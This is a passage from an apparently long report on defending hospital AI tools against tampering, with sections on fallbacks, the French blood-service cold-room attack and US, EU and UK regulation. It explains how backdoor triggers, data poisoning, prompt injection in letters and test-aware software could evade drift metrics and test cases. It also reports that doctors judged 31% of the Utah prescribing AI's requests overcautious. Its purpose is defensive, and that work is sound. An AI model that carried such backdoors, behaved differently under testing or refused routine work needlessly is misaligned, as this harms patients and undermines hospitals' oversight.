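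Network separation can't stop someone who connects a device between the scanner and the gateway, as Mirsky's team did in its hospital test. It also takes continuing work, because staff must learn which connections each machine needs and update the rules when equipment changes. A wrong rule could keep an emergency scan from reaching the radiologist.

### Cloud models that the vendor can change

A hospital that uses a model through a cloud service has no model file to hash. It sends a question to a named model, and the vendor decides which weights, hidden instructions and filters produce the answer. The vendor, or an attacker who controls its systems, can change any of these overnight. Every hospital that uses the model receives the change at the same time.

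Some vendors let customers choose a dated model version, which prevents an unexpected switch to new weights. The hospital should also ask whether the hidden instructions and filters stay fixed. Vendors retire old versions, which forces hospitals to switch to newer ones. A newer version isn't necessarily safer, so the hospital should repeat its security tests before each switch.

Remote attestation could in principle show that the cloud service is running the approved weights, if the vendor includes the model in the attestation record and gives customers the expected value to check against. Without attestation, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases and look for changed answers. If an update changes 1% of all answers, a set of 300 random cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one changed answer. The set would probably miss a change that affects only one rare drug.

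A vendor contract can require advance notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions both remain available. Attackers aren't bound by those terms, so a hospital that relies on the model for urgent care needs another way to work if it has to disconnect the service. A second cloud product may not work as a backup if it uses the same underlying model.

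## Detecting an attack, switching to a safe state and recovering

A hospital needs to arrange in advance another way to do an AI tool's work in case it suspects the tool and disconnects it. Engineers distinguish three ways for equipment to respond to a fault. *Fail-safe* equipment moves to a safe state, the condition least dangerous to the patient. *Fail-secure* equipment keeps its protection in place, even if that locks out authorized users. *Fail-operational* equipment keeps working, perhaps with fewer functions.

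In a power cut, a fire exit should unlock (fail-safe), a drug store should stay locked (fail-secure), and the lights over an operating table should switch to a battery (fail-operational). An AI agent that prepares discharges needs a mixture of these responses. If the program that checks its permissions crashes, the agent should no longer be able to propose drug changes, but the doctor must still be able to read the chart and prescribe.

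### Why switching a tool off is not always safe

| Tool | Effect of simply switching it off | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Image-triage model | Scans wait in order of arrival, so an urgent one may come last | Referring doctors mark urgent scans, and radiologists read them all |
| Sepsis alert | Warnings stop, and staff may take the silence as reassurance | A visible notice, and regular scoring by hand |
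| Note-writing tool | Clinicians lose time | Clinicians write their own notes, and unsigned AI drafts stay locked |
| Automated insulin pump | The patient may get no insulin | A pre-set dose rate, with finger-prick tests and injections ready |

US device rules define image-triage software as an addition to ordinary care, which remains the default for every patient, and forbid it to remove scans from the reading queue. A hospital that works this way can switch the model off at little risk. The risk is greater if the hospital has cut its night staff because the model picks out the urgent scans. After switching the model off, the hospital should also re-sort the scans already waiting, which will otherwise stay in the order the suspect model gave them.

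Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a sepsis alert stops working, staff see no warnings, just as they would if no patient had sepsis. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, requires equipment to show when someone has turned its alarms off. Software that calculates a sepsis score inside the EHR may fall outside that standard, but it needs the same kind of notice. While the alert is down, nurses can add up an early-warning score from pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs. Note-writing tools are often not regulated as medical devices, so the hospital has to define their safe state itself.

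Insulin pumps are the hardest case because stopping and continuing can both be dangerous. Pumps usually contain only fast-acting insulin, so a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become dangerously ill within hours. But a pump that keeps responding to false glucose readings can cause a fatal overdose. US rules require makers to keep treatment safe when a pump loses contact with its controller, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for devices that adjust treatment from body measurements, also covers fallback modes. A patient whose glucose is already low may need the pump to pause instead of returning to the pre-programmed rate. This fallback also fails if an attacker has changed the stored rate, so the automatic controller should not be able to write to the memory that holds it.

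### The attack on the French blood service

On the night of 1–2 November 2026, attackers changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the Établissement français du sang (EFS), France's national blood service. The rooms held donors' blood samples and frozen plasma, the liquid part of blood, for transfusions and making medicines. Coolworld, a refrigeration contractor, supplied the system for monitoring and controlling the rooms remotely, according to Boursorama's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*. Coolworld said the incident affected a component from another supplier and a limited number of its units.

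The attackers changed ordinary settings, and no AI was involved. *Le Canard enchaîné* reported that they had set rooms normally kept at −30 °C to 110 °C. Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres* points out that this was the setting, not the temperature of the rooms. The EFS confirmed only that the attackers had raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds to extremely high levels. TechRadar's *Cyberattaque contre l'Établissement français du sang* (2026) lists the temperatures actually reached as unknown.

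Alarms went off, and an on-call technician saw the temperatures rising. Staff regained control of some units and shut down others, then moved plasma and samples to other cold storage. They also cut remote access to the equipment. The EFS lost no blood products and kept collecting and distributing blood. Its deputy director, Sophie Le Cam, credited monitoring systems that were independent of the contractor.

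It is still unclear who was behind the attacks. France blamed an Iranian military hacking unit for attacks on shop freezers in October, but had not publicly attributed the later wave when Lotz (2026) reported on it in *It's not just supermarkets*. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks across Europe. Some experts doubted their claims, partly because the attackers may not have needed the stolen passwords that the groups published, according to KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026).

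The most useful lesson for clinical AI is to measure the patient, or the plasma, independently of the system that controls the treatment or the cooling. If the alarm had used only readings from the contractor's software, an attacker might have made it show −30 °C while the room warmed up. Paubox's *Iranian linked hackers expand attacks on critical systems* (2026) describes a July 2026 US advisory warning that Iranian-linked hackers can change what staff see on the screens of industrial equipment. For the insulin pump, the finger-prick test provides the independent reading, as the separate thermometer does for the plasma.

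Physical limits help because they work whatever commands the software sends. A mechanical switch could cut power to a freezer's defrosting heater above a fixed temperature, and a separate circuit could cap the insulin a pump delivers in an hour. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, makers should design a hazard out if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last.

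Health-ISAC, a network through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, gave much the same advice after the attack. KJZZ reported that Health-ISAC urged hospitals to take refrigeration controllers off the public internet, separate them from ordinary hospital networks, and add hard-wired cut-offs and independent temperature alarms. It also recommended keeping offline backups and training staff to operate machines by hand.

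Staff can use that training only if the alarm leaves them enough time. The condition is

*t*<sub>alarm</sub> + *t*<sub>response</sub> + *t*<sub>switch</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>,

where the terms on the left are the times until the alarm sounds, until someone arrives, and until the fallback is working, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time until damage occurs. Suppose that plasma spoils above −20 °C and a room at −30 °C warms by 5 °C an hour. Damage then begins after two hours. An alarm set at −25 °C uses up the first hour, which leaves one hour to reach the site and move the bags. An Athens butcher whose refrigeration settings hackers had changed said that a technician took about two hours to regain control, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C*. In this example a repair of that length would come too late, so the plasma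 would survive only if another cold room was ready. Ideally the spare room has no remote connection, or the attackers may be able to warm it too.

### Whether two safeguards fail together

Suppose that a hospital has two safeguards and that each misses 5% of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed).

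If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 25 of every 10,000 attacks (0.25%) get past both. If the second safeguard misses half of the attacks that got past the first, 250 (2.5%) get past both. Two alarms that read the same compromised sensor will miss the same attacks, so the second adds no protection and 500 (5%) get through.

The hospital can't tell which of these applies from the two separate 5% figures. It has to test both safeguards on the same attacks and count the attacks that both miss, which takes a large test. With 100 simulated attacks, it would see no double miss 78% of the time if the true rate was 0.25%, and 37% of the time if the true rate was 1%. It may learn more by listing what the safeguards share, such as a supplier, a network, an administrator account or training data.

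### Detecting tampering while the tool is running

Averages from live patients are as poor a guide to a targeted attack as accuracy tests before launch. Suppose that a model finds 90% of lung clots, and a trigger then hides one in 1,000 of the clots it would have found. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it finds, falls to

90% × 0.999 = 89.91%.

In a hospital with 1,000 confirmed clots a year, the model would miss about 100 anyway, and the trigger would add about one. For the drop of 0.09 percentage points to exceed the usual margin for chance, the hospital would need about

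0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.0009)² ≈ 427,000

confirmed clots, or more than 400 years of patients. A crude fault that cut sensitivity to 80% would be far easier to find, since 85 confirmed clots would reveal it about four times in five. The hospital also has to learn about the missed clots, and it may not do so until a patient comes back or dies.

Running test cases with known answers through the hospital's live system, for example every night, is a better way to find a replaced model or a changed threshold. An image model with fixed weights should give the same scan the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences, so one unexplained change is reason enough to investigate. Language models often vary their wording, so the test should check facts such as the drug and dose. The cases should resemble those of real patients and change regularly, because malicious software could recognise a familiar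 test and behave normally. These tests won't find a backdoor unless the cases contain its trigger.

A second model can catch an attack on a single patient, which averages can't. If the second model also finds 90% of clots and the trigger doesn't affect it, it will find nine in ten of the clots the attack hides. A radiologist has to check the scans on which the models disagree, which adds eight scans a day if they disagree on 4% of 200. Abtahi and colleagues would also compare the model with its previous two versions. An older version doesn't contain tampering introduced in the latest update, but it does contain any fault that was there from the start. The team has not assessed what such comparisons would cost.

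Input checks compare data with a source that the attacker may not control. For example, software could check kidney results in the EHR against the laboratory analyser's records each night. For clinical notes, Abtahi's team suggests looking for groups of entries with unusually similar wording, which might reveal patients reciting a script. But doctors often copy text from old notes, so this check could produce many false alarms.

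Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or accuracy, with or without an attacker. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts scores into bands and compares the share in each band with an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> / *e*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the earlier share in band *i*, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current share. Analysts often treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable. With two bands, flagged and not flagged, a rise in flagged scans from 10% to 15% gives a PSI of only about 0.02, although the model is flagging 50% more scans. If a trigger hides one in 1,000 of the scans the model would otherwise flag, the PSI is about 0.0000001, roughly a millionth of the 0.1 threshold. More bands would make the index more sensitive to broad changes but would hardly help detect the trigger.

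When an alarm goes off, the cause is often harmless, such as a new scanner or a flu season. Faults are common in hospital IT generally. *Indicateur sur l’origine des incidents déclarés pour le mois d'octobre* (2025), from CERT Santé, France's cyber-response team for healthcare, classed 54% of the incidents declared that month as non-malicious, including software bugs and lost telecom links. The National reported that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 left hundreds of British hospitals and surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information, and that Microsoft blamed an internal technical and capacity problem. A response plan that required proof of an attack would not have helped them that day.

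Investigators need a log of what happened to each patient, including the input, model version, retrieved documents, output, screen display and the clinician's decision. The log can use the same chained hashes as secure start-up, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain or delete its last entries, but the hospital can detect this by sending the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. These checks can reveal whether an entry was changed after it was written, but not whether it was true to begin with.

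### Who may stop the system, and on what evidence

It should take less authority to stop a tool than to restart it. The table gives one workable division.

| Evidence | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician doubts one output | Treat that patient without the tool | The clinician |
| Several odd outputs on one ward | Suspend the tool there and run the known test cases | The senior nurse or doctor on duty |
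| A failed test case or an unexpected file hash | Stop the tool throughout the hospital | The security lead or clinical safety lead on call, acting alone |
| A drift alarm with no other sign | Keep the tool running and investigate | The team that monitors it |
| A verified repair | Restart the tool | Both leads together |

How much evidence they need depends on the tool. Let *q* be the probability that someone has tampered with it, *L* the harm to expect if a tampered tool keeps running during the investigation, and *S* the harm from stopping it. Stopping is better when

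*qL* > *S*, or *q* > *S* / *L*.

If a tampered note-writing tool would do 100 times as much harm as having staff type notes themselves for a few hours, a just over 1% chance of tampering justifies stopping it. If stopping an insulin pump would do half as much harm as leaving a tampered one running, staff need to think tampering is more likely than not before they stop it. A good fallback reduces *S*, the harm from stopping, so it also lets staff act sooner and on weaker evidence.

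A hospital in the French town of Pontarlier faced this decision when attackers struck on the night of 18 to 19 October. *Intrusion en cours* (Vadot and Nicogossian, 2026), written by the hospital's security chief and an anthropologist, describes the first hours as a time to contain the attack before understanding it, and to save before repairing. That makes sense while an attack is spreading, but it also lets attackers use the hospital's caution against it.

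An attacker who can't alter the model may still be able to raise *q*. They could send strange scans to set off the input checks, plant an obvious injection in many letters, or phone the ward and pretend to be the vendor's security team. If the hospital then switches off image triage on a busy night, the attacker has delayed urgent scans. They might even want the hospital to switch to the fallback, for example if it is an old version with a flaw they know how to exploit.

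For this reason, staff should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. An outsider can easily send a burst of odd inputs, but would have to break into a second system to produce a false hash warning there. Before acting on a phone call from the vendor, staff should call back on a known number. They can block one sender or one ward's inputs instead of stopping the whole tool. They can also hide the tool's output from clinicians while it keeps running, which protects patients and lets investigators keep watching it.

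### Whether staff can still work without the tool

A fallback that depends on human skill gets weaker if people stop practising. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using data from four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

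That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

Loss of skill may not explain the drop in detection either. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, so the doctors had a much heavier workload. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Hurried examinations or a change in the patients could explain that better than dependence on the tool. The study did not randomise the doctors and can't show whether they would have recovered after a few weeks without AI, but it gives hospitals a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance before they need to rely on it.

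Evidence from outages suggests lack of preparation may be as much of a problem as lost skill. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 safety reports connected with EHR outages. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none. People file safety reports when something goes wrong, so the figure overstates how often procedures fail in general.

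Even well-prepared staff work more slowly by hand. OneBlood, a US blood supplier, kept operating manually after ransomware hit it in 2024, but the work took much longer and the available stock fell. It asked the more than 250 hospitals it served to activate their plans for critical blood shortages, according to ITPro's *US blood donation group hit by ransomware attack*. After that attack and two others, Health-ISAC and the American Hospital Association advised hospitals to include vital suppliers in their emergency plans. An AI vendor that many wards depend on belongs in those plans too.

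The outage may also be long. The National cites a US count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, with five outages lasting over a month. A radiology department might manage one night of reading every scan in order of arrival but fall far behind over a month. Drills should therefore cover staffing as well as technique. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without the AI tool and compare the results with its results from before it bought the tool. Patients seen in those sessions lose whatever benefit the tool provides, so simulated cases are better where they are realistic enough.

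### Recovering and finding the affected patients

Investigators need copies of the model files, settings, logs and computer memory before anyone reinstalls the software. Disconnecting a server from the network is usually better than switching it off, because most memory loses its contents without power. A hospital that needs the tool back quickly can restore it on another machine and leave the old one untouched. With a cloud model, the vendor holds most of the evidence, so the hospital should immediately ask the vendor to keep any logs it would normally delete.

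The hospital then installs a model whose hash matches the approved one and replaces the passwords and keys that the attacker could have read. It must also check the data, because a clean model that reads a false dosing protocol will still propose the wrong dose. If someone changed the protocol 20 days before anyone noticed, staff need to restore a copy that predates the tampering and then re-enter the genuine changes made since that copy.

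How a hospital finds the affected patients depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker inserted a false protocol, the hospital can search its logs for every answer that used it. A tampered image model requires more work. Suppose the model was in use for 180 days and read 200 scans a day. At five minutes each, radiologists would need 3,000 hours to reread all 36,000 scans. The hospital could instead run the scans through a verified model and have radiologists review only those on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 2%, radiologists have 720 scans to read, which takes 60 hours. Radiologists should read each scan before they see either model's answer, so that neither influences them.

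This shortcut leaves out any clot that both models missed. It also fails if the attacker altered the scans, because the verified model then receives the same false images. The hospital would have to find untouched copies, perhaps on the scanner, or ask patients to come back for another scan. If the logs are missing or unreliable, the hospital has to treat every patient the tool handled during that period as possibly affected.

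The hospital should first review patients who are still at risk from a wrong treatment. If the man with the lung clot went home with a dose from the false protocol, a phone call today could prevent a second clot. A patient whose tumour was erased from a scan also needs a quick review, but someone whose doctor rejected the false advice at the time probably doesn't. Staff must also correct the copies they sent to family doctors and other hospitals, or the false information may return in the next referral letter. Abtahi and colleagues warn that privacy rules can restrict comparisons across patients and institutions, so a hospital should decide in advance who may carry out these reviews.

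The tool can return in stages. It might run for a week with its output hidden, then on one ward with a person checking every result, and then more widely. If *n* cases pass without a fault, the hospital can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cases. This calculation covers ordinary faults but not those caused by a hidden trigger. If investigators still don't know how the attacker got in, it may be better to leave the tool off, because the attacker could change a clean copy on the same network just as easily.

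## What regulators require before and after a product is sold

During an attack, a hospital depends on things the maker must already have provided, such as useful logs, a way to restore an old version and a process for issuing fixes. Laws can require makers to provide them. Guidance describes what an agency expects, but a maker may satisfy the law another way. Industry bodies write voluntary standards, which makers can cite as evidence.

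| Text | Whom it covers | Force in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Makers that submit a connectable device for review | Law since March 2023 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Makers of devices with cybersecurity risks | Recommendation |
| FDA guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | Makers of AI devices | Draft |
| AAMI CR515, an industry report | Makers of machine-learning devices | Voluntary |
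| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Device makers | Law |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Makers of high-risk AI | Law, but applies to medical devices only from August 2028 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Most medium and large hospitals, among others | Binding through national laws |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK) | Device makers | Law |

### One image reader in US review

Suppose the firm whose model looks for lung clots wants to sell it in the United States. The FDA puts most AI devices in the middle of three risk classes. According to the Congressional Research Service, makers of devices in that class usually file a 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

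The model is also a "cyber device" under Section 524B of US device law, because it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a USB port as the ability to connect, because someone could use it to connect the device even if the maker never intended it.

The firm has three legal duties. First, it must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. Second, it must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Third, it must supply a software bill of materials. Failing to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under US law.

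The FDA's guidance recommends that the evidence include a threat model of the whole system around the device, including its suppliers and update servers. The maker should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. For the clot reader, that assumption covers attacks like the one by Mirsky's team, which connected a small computer between a scanner and the network. The maker should also describe how one attack could harm many patients at once, for example through a false update.

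The FDA wants makers to keep this security assessment separate from the ordinary safety assessment, because past incidents can't predict how likely an attack is. Makers should instead judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw. For example, a rare combination of settings might make the AI reader skip a scan. A safety engineer might accept this if it happened once in a million scans, but an attacker who learned the combination could cause it every time.

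The FDA recommends testing the software by feeding it malformed and unexpected files, scanning it for known flaws, and hiring or assigning people to try to break in. The test report should state who these testers were, how independent they were of the developers, and how long they spent. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year. These methods are good at finding files that crash the software reading them, but they may miss an adversarial scan, which is a valid file, unless the testers look for one.

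The February 2026 version of the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance changed little. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as an update to match the agency's new quality-management rules, issued under a procedure for minor changes.

### What the FDA and industry add for AI

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance for AI devices. According to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the draft covers data poisoning, model evasion (the use of adversarial examples), theft of a model or of details about its training data, data leakage, and attacks that make a model biased or less accurate over time. It also covers overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and so performs poorly on new ones.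 The National Law Review's list does not include prompt injection, although that may be the most obvious threat to a language model that reads letters.

The draft is still not final. On 1 October 2026, the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The year before, it was on the agency's second-tier list.

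FDA reviewers seem to be asking about these threats anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in questions about poisoning and control of training data, including some about products whose only connection is a USB port. The law firm is describing the experience of its own clients, whom it is paid to advise, so its account is weaker evidence than a count of the FDA's letters would be.

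AAMI CR515 comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body that writes device standards. Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in it, spread across a model's life cycle. They include compromised machine-learning libraries and attacks that change a model's output after the model has calculated the right answer. CR515 is meant to supplement an existing AAMI standard on security risk, so manufacturers can add these threats to a process they already use.

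The FDA has recognised CR515 since 19 February 2026, so makers can cite it in submissions but don't have to. In practice, the FDA may treat it much like a requirement. Eric Henry, a quality consultant, told trade magazine editor Arnett that he had seen the FDA copy passages from "optional" standards into its letters about deficient submissions. He also criticised CR515 for not explaining how its advice fits into the usual steps of software development. AAMI published it as a consensus report, which is quicker to produce and easier to approve than a full standard, and has no immediate plan to turn it into one.

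### Changing the model after the FDA has cleared it

Regulators have traditionally reviewed a device at a single point in time, but the clot reader will probably need retraining as scanners and patients change. In a predetermined change control plan, the firm describes what it will change and how it will test the result. Once the FDA approves the plan, the firm can release the changes it covers without a new submission.

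For example, the plan might allow yearly retraining on new scans if the model still finds at least 90% of clots in a fixed test set. It would not cover changing the model to look for tumours. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 sets out what a plan should contain and when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

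Retraining can also let in poisoned examples, and a backdoored model could easily pass the 90% test. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance doesn't fit this case well. It lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone as "unlikely to impact cybersecurity". If such a change needs a submission, the maker can send much shorter security documents.

That makes sense for ordinary software flaws, because retraining leaves the code unchanged, but it makes less sense for poisoning, which needs no change to the structure. The FDA does intend to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. A careful firm could also write its own safeguards into the plan, such as a provenance check on every new source of scans and a backdoor test before each release.

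### The European Union

To sell the clot reader in the EU, the firm must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. It requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify what protection against unauthorised access the device needs from its surroundings. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

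Because the reader needs that certificate, it is also a high-risk system under the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The FDA has so far listed these threats only in a draft. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction in a letter that changes a model's output seems to fall under the general duty. The article sets no minimum level of resistance, so a maker and a notified body could disagree about how much is enough.

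The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, delayed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly, so for years afterwards hospitals could use AI that never went through an Article 15 assessment.

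A separate reform, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where most high-risk requirements, including Article 15, no longer apply directly. The Commission could then write comparable requirements into device law. Supporters argue that the move would spare makers from two overlapping assessments. It would also leave devices without the clearest binding rules on poisoning and adversarial examples until replacements existed. The proposal would also require makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, which device law doesn't now explicitly require.

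NIS2 covers the hospital itself. Medium and large healthcare providers must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and keep plans for backup and recovery. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. A changed dosing protocol that harms patients could qualify, even if every system stays online. But the reporting period begins only when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, so a change that nobody notices does not trigger the deadlines.

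### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations are based on older EU rules and require makers to validate software and manage its risks, but do not mention attacks on AI. Some decision software that would need review by a notified body in the EU can still be sold in Great Britain on the maker's own declaration that it complies. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

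The MHRA has moved faster on the rules that apply after sale. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had to monitor their devices under stricter rules and report most serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death. If the clot reader missed a clot and the patient died, the firm would have to report it whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary error.

The AI Airlock, which the MHRA began in 2024, lets makers work with the regulator and the National Health Service on problems that current rules handle badly, such as how to monitor a model that changes. Taking part doesn't get a product approved or exempt its maker from the law. The results may shape later rules. At an industry conference in October 2026, US and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

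### Clinical software outside US device review

The clot reader is only one part of the hypothetical case. Congress has excluded several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA cannot regulate them as devices.

| Tool | Does the FDA review it as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the scan | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Software that only stores or displays scans | Usually not | Congress excluded storage and display |
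| EHR | Usually not | Congress excluded patient records |
| Language model that proposes an anticoagulant | It depends | Some decision support is exempt if a professional can check the basis |
| Note-writing tool | Often not | It may count as record-keeping or administration |
| General chatbot | Usually not | The maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment |
| Automated insulin pump | Yes | It delivers treatment |

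The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) interprets the decision support guidance as more open to documentation tools. The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules when such a tool adds a recommendation and a clinician remains involved. The tool must not analyse the medical image itself and must rely on well-understood and accepted sources.

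This approach relies on the clinician to catch mistakes, which is reasonable for accidental errors but not when an attacker has also edited the dosing protocol the clinician would check.

The rules for generative AI that does count as a device are also unsettled. In March 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing product from RecovryAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That status offers faster and closer work with reviewers but isn't permission to sell. In its August discussion paper, the FDA proposed judging such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that a device might have to pass a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance,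 so it imposes no requirements on makers.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions, reached patients by another legal route. US states license the people who may prescribe. Utah's Senate Bill 149 (2024) lets the state's AI office and licensing division agree not to enforce certain state rules against a named company during a trial (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic the first AI that could legally prescribe routine refills (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

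An agreement with Utah can't waive federal law. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but that some experts believe it now falls under the FDA's authority. The company wouldn't say whether it had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the Associated Press reported that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. The pilot's federal position therefore depends on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which a later administration could reverse. If Doctronic has submitted nothing to the FDA, Section 524B has not required it to file a plan for fixing vulnerabilities.

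Under Utah's own conditions, patients must show that they are in the state, and the AI must pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review described launch terms under which doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handled that class alone. Even 250 faultless renewals would show only that the error rate was probably below about 1.2%. They would show almost nothing about deliberate manipulation unless some of those patients had tried it. The Utah Department of Commerce announced measures including timeliness, cost and safety outcomes, but no specific test of resistance to attack.

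In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme. Their chairman said they had learned of it from the news. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (4 November 2026).

Doctors were still approving every renewal in October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported the first results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That leaves

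72% × 9% ≈ 6.5%

of all requests in which the AI would have renewed a prescription and the doctor disagreed. When the AI asked for more information instead, doctors considered 31% of its requests overcautious. The figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors in the programme, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. They still count against removing the doctor soon.

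Newer Utah pilots plan to do that in stages. Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 patients afterwards. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. At that minimum rate, a patient who tricked the AI would have a 90% chance of no doctor ever seeing the prescription. Acne creams are a good place to start because the harm is probably small, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for a blood thinner. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

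Utah's AI office says in a notice, quoted in The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, that a place in the sandbox doesn't mean the state has approved, endorsed or certified the product. The pilot therefore isn't evidence that anyone has tested Doctronic's security.

### What clearance tells a hospital

FDA clearance is stronger evidence than that, but the reviewers mostly judge documents and test results that the maker supplies, and the FDA states that no device can be completely secure. Clearance means that the maker has given a reasonable account of the threats to the device and the controls against them, for the version and uses that the agency reviewed.

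Hospitals usually can't read that account. The public summary of a 510(k) describes the product, the older device the maker compared it to and the main performance tests. US rules for these summaries don't call for the threat model or the penetration-test report, so counting the summaries that mention adversarial testing could badly understate how much of it makers did. The FDA does recommend giving users some security information in the labelling, including the software bill of materials, the device's backup modes and the date support ends. A hospital that wants the test results has to ask for them before it signs a contract.

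Enforcement so far has relied on older law. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle US allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with vulnerable software and misrepresented their security. The settlement was not a finding of liability, and the machines were not clinical AI. The case was brought under the False Claims Act, which punishes false statements made to obtain public money. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the Justice Department is continuing its programme of cyber-fraud cases. The Act gives makers a reason to be honest with public buyers, but a firm that promised little about security would have less to fear, because the Act punishes the false statement.

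### Too weak or too slow

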